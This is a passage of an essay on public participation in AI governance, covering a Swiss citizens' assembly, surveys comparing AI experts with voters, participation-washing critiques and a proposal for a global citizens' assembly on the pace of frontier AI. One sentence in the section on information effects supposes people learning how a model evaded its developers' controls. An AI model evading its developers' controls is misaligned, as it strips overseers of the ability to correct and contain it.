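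The participants had more control over the agenda than people in the companies' exercises did. They identified eight groups of issues, narrowed these to five and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practices, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. But no public authority had promised to consider the proposals, and the organisers described them only as a basis for further reflection.

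The organisers may also have influenced the results without intending to. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk on the first day and spoke again on the second, and one of the proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. An organiser with nothing to gain would have avoided this doubt. However, the participants rated the organisers as very neutral, and they may well have wanted the funding anyway, since 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly.

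### Where experts and the public differ

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of the same 18 possible harms, from invasions of privacy to the collapse of civilisation.

Voters thought the risks more likely and more damaging than the experts did. They were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, and also considered existential catastrophes more likely. But the two groups ranked the types of harm similarly, and both thought existential catastrophes less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse if they happened. The researchers could not tell whether the experts were too complacent or the voters too alarmed.

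Calling one group "experts" exaggerates the difference in knowledge between the two groups compared. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 1.5 per cent of them took part. Publishing at such a conference shows contributory expertise in machine learning, but not in terrorism, war or the economy, which many of the scenarios were about.

More than half of the voters and more than half of the experts wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage the risks. About 26 per cent of the voters and 15 per cent of the experts preferred technology companies, and voters were more wary of national governments. The two groups disagreed more sharply about the pace of AI development. Voters were more likely to want it to slow down, and experts were more likely to want to maintain or accelerate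 it.

Voters' higher estimates of risk may partly explain this, but so may the two groups' different interests. AI researchers' careers depend on progress in the field, while a voter may expect to lose a job because of it. Better forecasts would not necessarily make the two groups agree.

In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56 per cent of experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Yet majorities of both groups were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A politician therefore can't assume that people who are optimistic about a technology want it left unregulated.

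### How answers depend on the question and the information

Single figures from surveys about who should govern AI are hard to interpret. Most of the American voters chose international bodies, but in the Swiss survey only 7 per cent chose international organisations, while 31 per cent chose their own government and 27 per cent did not know. The Swiss may trust their government more. The options also differed, since the American survey grouped treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations in one answer, while the Swiss survey listed non-governmental organisations with expert committees as a separate choice. Nobody can tell from these two surveys how much of the difference comes from the countries and how much from the wording. Testing the effect of wording would require giving different versions of the question to random halves of the same sample.

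Broad questions can also hide disagreement. Anthropic found that Americans of different parties, regions and levels of education largely agreed about AI and wanted accountability from the companies that build it. People who agree on accountability may still disagree about whether to use government licences, lawsuits or voluntary tests. Similarly, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) argues that although demand for regulation is growing, polls indicate only broadly which rules people would accept.

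Information can also change people's views. *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL), summarises an experiment by Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, who compared a control group with people who took part in a deliberation. After learning about specific uses of AI in decision-making, the participants became more supportive of it overall. The Swiss participants also viewed AI more favourably by the end, although that assembly had no control group.

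This gives the deficit model some support, because learning about a technology did make people more favourable to it. But the experiment was about particular uses of AI, and people who learned how a model had evaded its developers' controls might have become less favourable. The Swiss participants became more favourable to AI but still asked for audits, new laws and limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

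### Participation after the decision

Critics object that an organisation can use participation to make its decisions look legitimate without giving anyone power over them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues called this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). Delgado, Yang and colleagues found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that AI projects mostly consulted people and seldom shared control over the important decisions. The criticism applies to governments too. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) lists disconnection from decision-making among the persistent problems of public participation.

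The organisers have partial answers. Huang and colleagues argued that people who disagree with the principles may still accept them if the procedure was fair, and that everyone in their exercise had an equal chance to vote and propose rules. They also published the data so that others could criticise their choices. OpenAI released its data too, and admitted that a process with so many automated steps might not be legitimate enough. The Collective Intelligence Project argued in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that choices about AI agents are already being made by default, and that laboratories should not make them alone.

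That last argument is a good reason to consult people now, even imperfectly, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A company can consult people about an agent's manners and still decide alone whether to release it. Giving participants equal votes doesn't make an exercise fair if the sponsor has already removed the most important choice. Jasanoff's case for accountability also requires that people be able to question the sponsor's assumptions and get an answer.

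Sponsors could make token participation easier to detect by saying in advance which decisions are open and who will make them, and by explaining afterwards why they rejected a proposal. OpenAI did part of this when it described its review and acknowledged that it had set some changes aside. The Belgian government published the citizens' report in full, but its replies were mostly praise. A sponsor need not adopt everything a panel suggests, especially if a proposal rests on a factual mistake, but unless the sponsor explains a rejection, nobody can tell whether it disagreed with the panel's facts or with the panel's values.

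### A public decision on the pace of AI

Several newer proposals would give citizens a larger role. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a call for a permanent one in Britain. Connected by Data, the interim secretariat of the *Citizens' Track on AI*, is campaigning to include citizens' deliberation in international negotiations. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) reports that the Brussels regional government planned an assembly of about 65 residents for autumn 2026. It will consider responsible and sustainable digital technology in general and make recommendations to the government.

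The most ambitious proposal concerns how fast companies should develop the most powerful models, a question the corporate exercises left out. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

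Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would likewise do better by slowing down together, but each fears that its rivals will continue. Each therefore needs reliable evidence that the others are complying, and a witness they all trust. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own definitions of danger would not reassure a rival government.

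The argument holds only if the players really prefer a shared slowdown. If a government would rather win the race than share a safer outcome, it has a reason to continue even when it trusts everyone else to stop, and no witness can remove that reason. A global assembly might still make racing politically harder by showing that people in rival countries want the same limits. Its members could legitimately say how much delay they would accept for a given gain in safety, but they would need independent evaluators to tell them what a delay would achieve and whether the companies had slowed down.
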